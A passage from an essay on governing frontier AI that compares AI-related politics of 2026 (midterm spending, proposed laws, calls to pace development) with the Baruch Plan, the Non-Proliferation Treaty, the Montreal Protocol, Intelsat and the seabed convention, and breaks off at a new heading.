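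Bores's defeat may have hurt the winners more than it helped them. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Another prominent donor, Ron Conway, announced in October that he would give no more. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by then a backlash in both parties had made the AI groups change tactics.

Money did not reliably buy results or loyalty. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported the state AI rules its donors oppose. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, warns that the rich can outbid everyone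 else for political influence and that only collective action can stop them. The election supports the claim about collective action better than the claim about money. Still, Musk was spending on much more than AI policy, and his candidates would have lost votes anyway in a bad year for Republicans.

In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second question combined AI with data centres, so the result cannot show how many voters were thinking about frontier models and how many about their electricity bills. Neither question was about who should own AI companies or control their systems.

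Voters in 43 cities restricted local data centres. Olson's theory helps to explain why people organised against data centres before they organised for shared ownership. A data centre affects a limited number of neighbours, who know one another and can see what they stand to lose, whereas the benefits of shared ownership would be spread among millions of strangers. But if many cities block new data centres, existing ones become more valuable, and their owners gain an advantage over rivals that have yet to build.

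### What Congress could pass

In late September, Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI before the elections, except possibly on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, has a stronger reason to act. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety.

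Opponents can still block a law more easily than supporters can pass one, because a senator or donor who wants to stop a bill needs to succeed at only one stage. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to stay united and win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override him. Some incoming committee leaders have resisted a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

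A safety law could attract enough Republicans to pass, since Obernolte helped write the FRONTIER Act and the Republican representative Celeste Maloy is preparing another AI bill with two Democrats. Sanders's levy is much less likely to pass. His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced with the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. A pause could stop one firm from pulling ahead, but the agency would decide who could resume and when, the kind of control over entry that worried Stigler.

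### Calls to slow down

Some of the companies have asked for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, and Musk endorsed Amodei's position. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

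In assurance-game terms, resident evaluators could raise each developer's confidence that the others are also holding back. But they could do little about a developer that preferred to race regardless of what the others did. Coordinating the pace of development could also break antitrust law, and smaller rivals might reasonably ask whether the leaders were slowing down for safety or to protect their lead.

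The evaluators might also help guard against secret uses of AI. Because they would work inside a laboratory every day, they could notice an unreleased model, or an executive using one for purposes he had not disclosed to the board. What they could do about it would depend on what the company let them see, whom they were free to tell, and whether it could dismiss them for telling.

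## The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

An American law that slowed AI development would not bind a Chinese laboratory, so mutual restraint needs an agreement between states. The longest effort to reach such agreements has been over nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the bomb under the control of an international body, but the plan failed. In 1968 the Americans and the Soviets, by then heavily armed against each other, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to keep the bomb from most other countries and has largely held.

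### Why inspection alone would fail

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, how the world could control atomic energy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the bomb, led the committee's technical advisers. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished that March, unanimously rejected the obvious answer, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors.

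Making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs involve many of the same steps, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product. The committee cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Talented people would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognise a new method of making bomb material. Suspicion would also create more suspicion, since a government that doubted its neighbour's word would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

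The committee proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. This would make inspection much simpler, because any such plant run by anyone else would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The Authority would do its own research to stay ahead of anyone trying to cheat. It would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country could seize them all if the system collapsed. Part of the plan relied on the committee's mistaken belief that it was technically possible to treat nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

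### Baruch's plan and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. The Senate could have blocked any treaty. Baruch revised the proposal to return mining and refining to private companies and to add penalties. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the controls and penalties were working.

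Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the argument over the veto was pointless. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, which other countries could wage without the Security Council's permission. But the United States and its friends dominated the council, so the demand that the Soviet Union give up its veto over penalties gave it a good reason to refuse.

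Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In July he said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to a press report in Papers Past's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*. The Soviet position later softened, at least on paper. In October one of Gromyko's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet side appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council.

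On 30 December 1946 the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote had no effect.

### Who gives up an advantage first

The two governments disagreed most about which steps should come first. Each wanted the other to give up an advantage, and neither would give up its own before it trusted the other.

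| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early step | The Soviet Union reveals its uranium and its plants | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | International controls take full effect |
| If the deal collapses in between | The United States has bombs and knows where to aim them | The United States has no bombs and cannot tell whether the Soviet Union is building any |

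Negotiators often solve this kind of problem by dividing the exchange into small steps. Suppose each side's advantage is worth 100 points and the two take turns giving up 10 at a time. If one side walks out, the other has lost at most 10 points more than it has received. This works for tanks or missiles, which governments can scrap in batches. The Soviet advantage in 1946 was secrecy, which is hard to divide. Once the Americans had a map of the Soviet plants, the Soviets could not take that knowledge back, and the Americans would have needed only a few remaining bombs to threaten everything on the map. The US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, told Truman that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium supplies. He said Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

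*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had left the order of most steps to negotiation, on the grounds that it affected whether countries would accept the plan but not whether the plan would work. The report also reassured Americans, in a text the Soviets could read too, that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition.

Inspection presented a similar difficulty. Inspectors who could look closely enough to rule out a secret bomb would also learn where an attacker should strike. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to the Soviets like a threat to their existence. Better information reassures both players in an assurance game, but the information from these inspections would have changed which side was stronger.

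### Whether a deal was ever possible

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The historian David Holloway examined Stalin's cables for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He found that Stalin followed the talks closely, but cautions that this does not mean Stalin wanted an agreement. Gromyko wrote forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his.

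American support was also weak. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that the army was shrinking and officials regarded the bomb as the main counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda.

Others have disagreed about how sincere the offer was. The historian Shane Maddock has called Baruch's plan a propaganda ploy, while *The Baruch Plan*, a 1970s study by the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on National Security, called it an early and serious attempt. Oppenheimer held the Soviet government largely responsible but thought his own side had been wrong to rely on UN debates instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

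The evidence about Stalin suggests that an agreement was probably not possible in 1946, but there may have been a better chance earlier. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. No country had a bomb yet, so none would have had to disarm first. However, Soviet spies already knew about the project, and Stalin might have used the talks just to learn more.

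The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1944 that the American lead would last no more than three or four years. Many officials had expected it to last much longer, and one American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

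For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, which seems like a decisive strategic advantage. Several American generals wanted to use them before the Soviet Union caught up. According to one listener, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, argued in a speech for attacking first. Truman's government did not attack, and Zaidi and Dafoe explain this by both its capabilities and its preferences.

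The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, with too few crews and aircraft ready to deliver them. Soviet atomic plants were scattered, and American planners did not know where most were. The Soviet army had 175 divisions, and the planners expected it to overrun much of Europe in a general war and stay for at least a year. The bomb did not work well as a silent threat either. Byrnes hoped in 1945 that it would make the Soviets more flexible about postwar Europe, but it did not, and he turned to cooperation.

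American voters wanted their soldiers home, and some officials thought a surprise attack would violate the country's principles. Others saw no hurry, because they underestimated Soviet progress and expected alliances and economic aid to contain Soviet expansion. Talk of a preventive war became common in Congress only in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended.

The American lead was real but hard to convert into control. The United States needed years to build enough bombs and bombers, and in that time the Soviet Union built its own bomb. A country with the best AI might face similar delays if it needed new factories, robots or weapons to exploit its lead. But the country could copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owned within days, whereas the Americans had to make each bomb separately. An AI that was good at hacking or intelligence work might also find the targets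 that American planners could not.

American restraint also depended partly on not knowing how much progress the Soviets had made. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible evidence of that progress could have triggered a war. Verification can make the leading state more likely to strike if it shows that a rival is about to catch up, unless both have already agreed on what happens next.

### The bargain of 1968

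Governments gave up on international ownership in the 1950s. President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, announced in 1953, offered other countries nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to check such promises. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), prospectors had by then found so much uranium that owning all the mines was no longer practical.

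The programme spread reactors faster than safeguards. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture slides, criticises the programme's designers for paying too little attention to small diversions of material, even though a few bombs could do enormous damage. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Ireland first called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The two superpowers became more interested after China's first test in 1964, and neither wanted West Germany to have the bomb. In 1966 the United States dropped a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviets feared would give West Germans access to the weapons. This cleared the way for the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970.

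The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their arsenals, but they promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promised never to build or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, and in exchange gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. Any member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. About 190 countries belong to the treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

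### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The agency checks a plant's nuclear material much as an auditor checks a company's cash. For each site and period it calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store opens the month with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should then hold 105 kilograms. If inspectors measure 104.6, the missing 0.4 kilograms may be theft or measurement error. The agency assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium might be enough for a bomb, so losing 0.4 kilograms in one month is not an emergency, but losing that much every month would add up to 8 kilograms in 20 months.

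Measurement errors matter more in large plants. Suppose a factory that extracts plutonium from used fuel handles 8,000 kilograms a year, and the standard error of the yearly balance is 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft only if the loss is at least about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kilograms, enough for 33 bombs. If they calculate the balance monthly with the same percentage error, they can detect a loss of about 22 kilograms, still nearly enough for three bombs. The agency therefore also uses cameras, tamper-proof seals and inspectors who stay at the plant. Ordinary power stations are much easier to monitor, because their fuel comes in large sealed assemblies that inspectors can count.

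Accounting can show only that a country has not diverted the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to buildings they had regularly visited. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets it visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

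The IAEA does all this on a regular budget of somewhat more than 400 million euros a year, over a third of which goes to safeguards. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spends more on compute in a week than the whole agency receives in a year. Member governments set the budget and have seldom let it grow much faster than inflation, even as the amount of material under safeguards has increased.

### Other reasons countries held back

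The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish the offender, and a permanent member of the Council may protect it. Governments have therefore relied heavily on pressure from allies and suppliers. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, the United States threatened its security ties and reactor financing, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

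Promises of protection also have a commitment problem. Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Ukraine had never had full control of those warheads, but it had given up its leverage by the time Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

India's 1974 nuclear test prompted the main exporters of nuclear equipment to coordinate their rules in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that placed all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. In 2008 the group exempted India from this requirement at American urging, even though India had stayed outside the treaty and kept its nuclear weapons.

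### How much the treaty achieved

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. Today there are nine such states: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The number has not risen since North Korea's first test in 2006. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

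Comparing Kennedy's forecast with the outcome overstates the treaty's effect, because his forecast largely reflected how many countries would be able to build a bomb, and many never wanted one. The treaty also looks more effective than it was because countries that don't want a bomb are more likely to sign. If 90 uninterested countries sign and ten interested ones refuse, no member will build a bomb, even if the treaty changes nobody's mind.

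The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study. They modelled which countries were likely to join the treaty and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller, also a political scientist, attributes much of the restraint to American sanctions. He found that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions has deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes, while the countries that defied it mostly had little to lose. The two explanations are compatible, because the treaty defines violations and inspectors help expose them, but someone else has to punish violators.

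North Korea is the only country to have built nuclear weapons after joining the treaty. It signed in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992, and they soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Years of negotiation delayed its programme, but it announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors had detected the problem, but other governments could not agree on a penalty severe enough to stop the programme. Iran concealed an enrichment plant until 2002 and later accepted strict limits, which lapsed in practice after the United States left the deal in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Inspectors then lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

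India has long called the treaty discriminatory because it allows five countries to keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. The five have reduced their stocks, though mainly through American and Russian decisions at the end of the Cold War. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Carnegie Endowment (2005) counted 27,000, and there are around 12,000 now. But the five are modernising their weapons, and China is adding to its arsenal. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

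The charge that the treaty preserves a small club of nuclear states is therefore largely correct, though most countries outside the club also benefit when their neighbours have no bombs. The Soviet Union, not the treaty, ended the American monopoly by building its own bomb, which led to an arms race that could have destroyed both countries. The NPT limited the number of states that could follow.

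### What carries over to AI

The few leaders in AI depend on a handful of chip suppliers, a bottleneck that resembles uranium in 1946. Large data centres also need so much power that they are hard to hide. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore concentrate on chips and data centres. But the uranium bottleneck lasted less than ten years, and more efficient algorithms or new chip factories could weaken the chip bottleneck.

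Material accounting can detect stolen plutonium because the store then holds less. It would work for chips too, but not for models, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. A stolen model could also be used much sooner than stolen nuclear designs. A thief who already has enough chips could run the model the same day, whereas Pakistan needed about a decade to produce a bomb after the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan brought enrichment designs there from the Netherlands in the mid-1970s.

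Most reactors run on uranium far too weakly enriched for a bomb, so countries could accept the NPT's bargain and still have nuclear power. Much of the value of AI, by contrast, comes from general models that can serve a bank and an army equally well, so a country that gave up the most capable models would also give up civilian income. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead AI development, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, and would lobby against giving up these models. An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would have to promise a reliable share of the benefits to countries that gave them up, or it would preserve the leaders' advantage.

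Additional nuclear weapons add less security once a country can retaliate after any attack. This helped the superpowers accept limits, because a few thousand more warheads would not have let either of them win. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point in AI after which further improvements add less power. Leaders who expect each improvement to bring more power will find it harder to agree on a stopping point, and they have seen no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

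AI inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. Baruch worried that a year's warning was too short for the Security Council to debate a response. A developer that secretly resumed a paused training run could finish it in less than seven months, the average American lead over China. Oppenheimer's group wanted an authority that knew as much as the people it was watching, and CAISI, the American testing centre, is far from meeting that standard.

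## The Montreal Protocol, Intelsat and the law of the seabed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading countries keep their advantage. In three other negotiations, the United States was ahead in the technology and had to decide whether to share the gains with other countries or act alone. It led the push for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1964 it gave other countries part-ownership of Intelsat, a worldwide satellite network. But it refused to join the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, mainly because of the plan for sharing deep-seabed minerals.

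### Why Washington wanted a treaty on ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and damage the ozone layer, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States then accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. American consumers soon responded to the warning by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008).

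The American government could justify strict limits even if no other country followed. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars. It put the benefits, mostly from avoided cancers, at $1,373 billion if the country acted alone and $3,575 billion if the rest of the world joined. The countries were therefore what Olson called a "privileged" group, in which one member gains enough to act alone. The United States still had a strong reason to recruit others, because their participation would bring it another $2.2 trillion in benefits at no extra cost. Sunstein notes that the agency may have had an interest in favourable numbers, and the estimates count deaths as far ahead as 2165. But even a fiftieth of the estimated benefit from acting alone would have covered the cost.

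The Reagan administration's budget office opposed strict controls until the president's economic advisers found that the benefits far exceeded the costs. American chemical companies changed their position in 1986, apparently because they had made progress on substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) that the few companies making CFCs were also the ones best placed to make the replacements, and that the protocol created a market for the replacements as it closed the market for CFCs.

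European governments were more cautious. Britain wanted to protect its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, and France and Italy also preferred to wait for more evidence. The United States proposed a 95 percent cut, the Europeans proposed a freeze, and they settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998. Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the scientists' warning, and it took effect in January 1989. They later tightened it to a full phase-out.

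### How the trade ban made joining worthwhile

A few countries acting together could not have protected the ozone layer for long, because CFC production would have moved to countries that did not limit it. The protocol therefore banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. Barrett regards the ban as the main reason nearly every country joined.

His argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose 101 countries of equal size trade with one another, and giving up CFCs leaves each country 40 points worse off, even after counting what it gains from its own restraint. Countries that join the treaty stop trading with those that stay out, and every country loses 1 point for each trading partner it loses.

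| Other countries that have joined | Trade lost by joining | Trade lost by staying out | Net gain from joining, after the 40-point cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | −140 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | −40 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | +60 |

Once more than 70 others have joined, every remaining country does better inside. With *n* other countries, a net cost *c* of joining and a loss of *t* for each trading partner lost, the tipping point is (*n* + *c*/*t*)/2. Without the trade ban, each country would do better outside no matter how many others joined, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The ban turns this into an assurance game, in which countries join if they expect enough others to do so. The ban would not work if the cost were above 100 points, because even the last country would rather lose all its trade than join.

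The example simplifies a model from Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. They explain that a treaty can make the tipping point easier to reach by taking effect only after enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption, so no country had to make cuts or give up trade while most of the market remained outside. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite Wagner (2016), *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, as evidence that early members caused others to join.

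Poorer countries had done little of the damage and objected to paying for the repair. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but India, which planned to expand its CFC production, still stayed out at first. In 1990 members created a fund to cover poorer countries' compliance costs, with an initial $240 million from rich countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the example, a fund that paid half of the 40-point cost would lower the tipping point from 70 countries to 60. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the money allocated to developing countries by June 2026 at $4.5 billion. That is a small sum for a global agreement, and it was enough because the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheap.

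Members report how much they produce, import and export, but other countries don't have to rely on those reports, because CFCs spread through the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and a year later another team traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government shut down illegal producers, and emissions fell again. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), members have never had to use the trade ban against a country that refused to join, because the threat was enough.

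### What Kyoto lacked

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions but gave no country a strong reason to join or comply. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes between 2008 and 2012 was supposed to make up 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to agree to its limit for that period, so it could demand a generous one or leave. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. Its emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above that target, and in 2011 it announced its withdrawal.

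The United States never ratified Kyoto. In 1997 the Senate had unanimously opposed any agreement that hurt the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. Sunstein attributes the contrast with Montreal mainly to self-interest, since leading forecasts showed that the United States would pay more than any other country and suffer less from climate change than many. He also rejects the idea that Europe was simply more virtuous, because many countries that accepted limits under Kyoto had promised little beyond what economic changes had already achieved.

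A trade ban would have been harder to use in a climate treaty. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't tell from a steel beam how much coal went into making it. The Montreal negotiators had considered banning goods made with CFCs as well as those containing them, but experts found this impracticable. Barrett also warns that a threat to cut off most trade is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the countries that made it, and that an unfair one could start a trade war.

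Barrett recommended splitting the climate problem into separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. Governments did this for hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, by adding them to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. The American Senate approved the change by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. American companies had substitutes to sell by then, as they had in 1987. This supports Barrett's view that treaty design matters, but it also shows that agreement is much easier when the leading companies expect to profit from it.

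### How Intelsat shared a satellite network

In 1961 the Soviet Union was winning the space race, but the United States was well ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy promised a worldwide satellite system in the same speech in which he proposed the moon landing. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build it with other countries, and in 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own it.

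Intelsat's members put in capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment. They also had free access to the inventions and technical data. Each member's votes depended on its expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Counting long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, further raised the American share of the votes. That share began at 60.1 percent, and limits on new members' votes kept it from falling below 50.5 percent.

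Although Washington had a majority, important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European government had to agree. If members were deadlocked for 60 days over matters such as budgets or launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 points, which those three countries could meet together. The Europeans could therefore delay such decisions but not block them forever. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

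Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, gives reasons why the United States shared a satellite technology it could have developed alone. During the Cold War, a shared network would win goodwill in developing countries and carry American broadcasts there, while an imposed one would have looked like domination. The main alternative, a network owned by the telephone monopoly AT&T, would have served mostly rich countries because its low, moving satellites needed expensive ground stations. The United States also needed other governments to permit ground stations on their territory and agree on radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country.

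European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted the American majority in return for a promise to renegotiate, and both sides expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and ended COMSAT's management of the network by 1979. The United States had already used its early majority for the choice it cared about most, a system of satellites that stay above one spot on the equator and work with simple ground stations.

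Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It then lost business to domestic and regional satellites and, in the 1990s, to fibre-optic cables. Because it could not charge poor countries more than rich ones for the same service, competition on the busy routes forced prices down everywhere. After the Cold War the United States had less reason to support Intelsat, and in 2001 the members turned it into a private company. A European competitor, SES, bought it in 2025. SpaceX now owns more than half of the world's working satellites, so shared ownership of one network did not prevent a single company from dominating the next technology.

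### The case for an Intelsat for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI as good as the most capable people at nearly all economically important mental work. They expect most uses of AGI to be commercial, so they offer Intelsat as a complement to the usual models, the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb and the European physics laboratory CERN. They don't claim it is clearly better than either. The United States could keep the largest vote while its allies received a share of the returns and some say over important decisions.

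Intelsat's speed is another attraction. Its founders took two years to get from the American law to a signed agreement, largely because they negotiated in a small group and postponed the hardest questions. Forethought also argues that larger profits could make an AI agreement easier to reach, since even a small share might be worth an enormous amount. Its report leaves open whether an international project is a good idea.

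The promise to renegotiate might not be kept in the case of AI. American negotiators kept it in 1973, when European technology was catching up and the satellites still needed foreign ground stations. If AI improved its own successors, the American lead could be larger at the second negotiation than at the first, and the allies would be asking for more control when the United States needed them least. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a growing lead would make the trade less attractive to Washington. The interim agreement would therefore have to include safeguards, such as a rule that the most capable model can run only in data centres that several members control together.

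A follow-up, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, says most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI development and preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Intelsat offers little guidance on either, because its near-monopoly gave nobody the means to control a government, and competitors eventually ended it. A monopoly on AGI could produce the winner-take-all outcome that the project was meant to prevent, particularly if the country with most of the votes also hosted the data centres.

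In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader objected that an AGI project with many members could hardly keep its technology from spreading. Intelsat's members were entitled to its technical data, but this did little harm because they still needed an American rocket to launch a satellite. A member given a finished AI model could use it immediately if it had the chips. Forethought suggests giving full access only to a few founding members, but the others would then have to trust those founders. The project would also leave out China, as Intelsat left out the Soviet Union. The Soviets responded by building a small satellite network, while China already has models only months behind the American ones.

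### Seabed minerals as a common heritage

Lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific, far from any country's coast. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating such minerals as the "common heritage of mankind" before countries with the technology to mine them could claim them. The United States was receptive at first. In 1970 President Richard Nixon proposed a treaty under which governments would give up claims to the deep seabed and pass part of the mining royalties to developing countries.

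By the time negotiators finished the convention in 1982, it required much more than royalties. A new International Seabed Authority would license all mining. Each company had to propose two sites of similar value, so that the Authority could keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Companies also had to sell the Enterprise their technology on commercial terms if it could not buy the equipment elsewhere. Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Under one payment option, a company owed 5 percent of the value of its metals for the first ten years and 12 percent afterwards. For a mine producing $500 million of metal a year, that would have been $25 million a year at first and $60 million later.

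President Ronald Reagan refused to sign. He objected to the forced sale of technology, the production limits, the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's council, and a rule that could have bound the United States to later amendments without its consent. American companies had also acquired a stake since Nixon's proposal, as members of several of the international groups that had explored the Pacific. One of these groups had lifted hundreds of tonnes of nodules to the surface in a 1978 test.

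The United States lost little by staying out of the convention. Its navy wanted the convention's guarantee of passage through straits and other countries' waters, and in 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow those rules as established custom and expect others to do the same. Other governments were very unlikely to close a strait to American warships over nickel royalties, so they had no equivalent of the Montreal trade ban.

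The convention was about to take effect in 1994 with almost no rich members, which would have left the Authority short of both money and mining companies. Governments therefore negotiated a further agreement that removed most of what Reagan had opposed:

- Companies no longer had to sell their technology to the Enterprise.
- Production limits and the detailed payment schedule disappeared.
- Members no longer had to finance the Enterprise's first mine.
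- The United States would have a guaranteed seat on the council if it joined.

Most rich countries then joined. President Bill Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on the convention, which needs 67 votes. In 2012, 34 Republican senators said they would oppose it, just enough to block it. The other countries had given up much of their claim without getting a commitment from the United States in return. Low metal prices had made the concession easier, since few people expected any mining soon.

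### American licences for the deep sea

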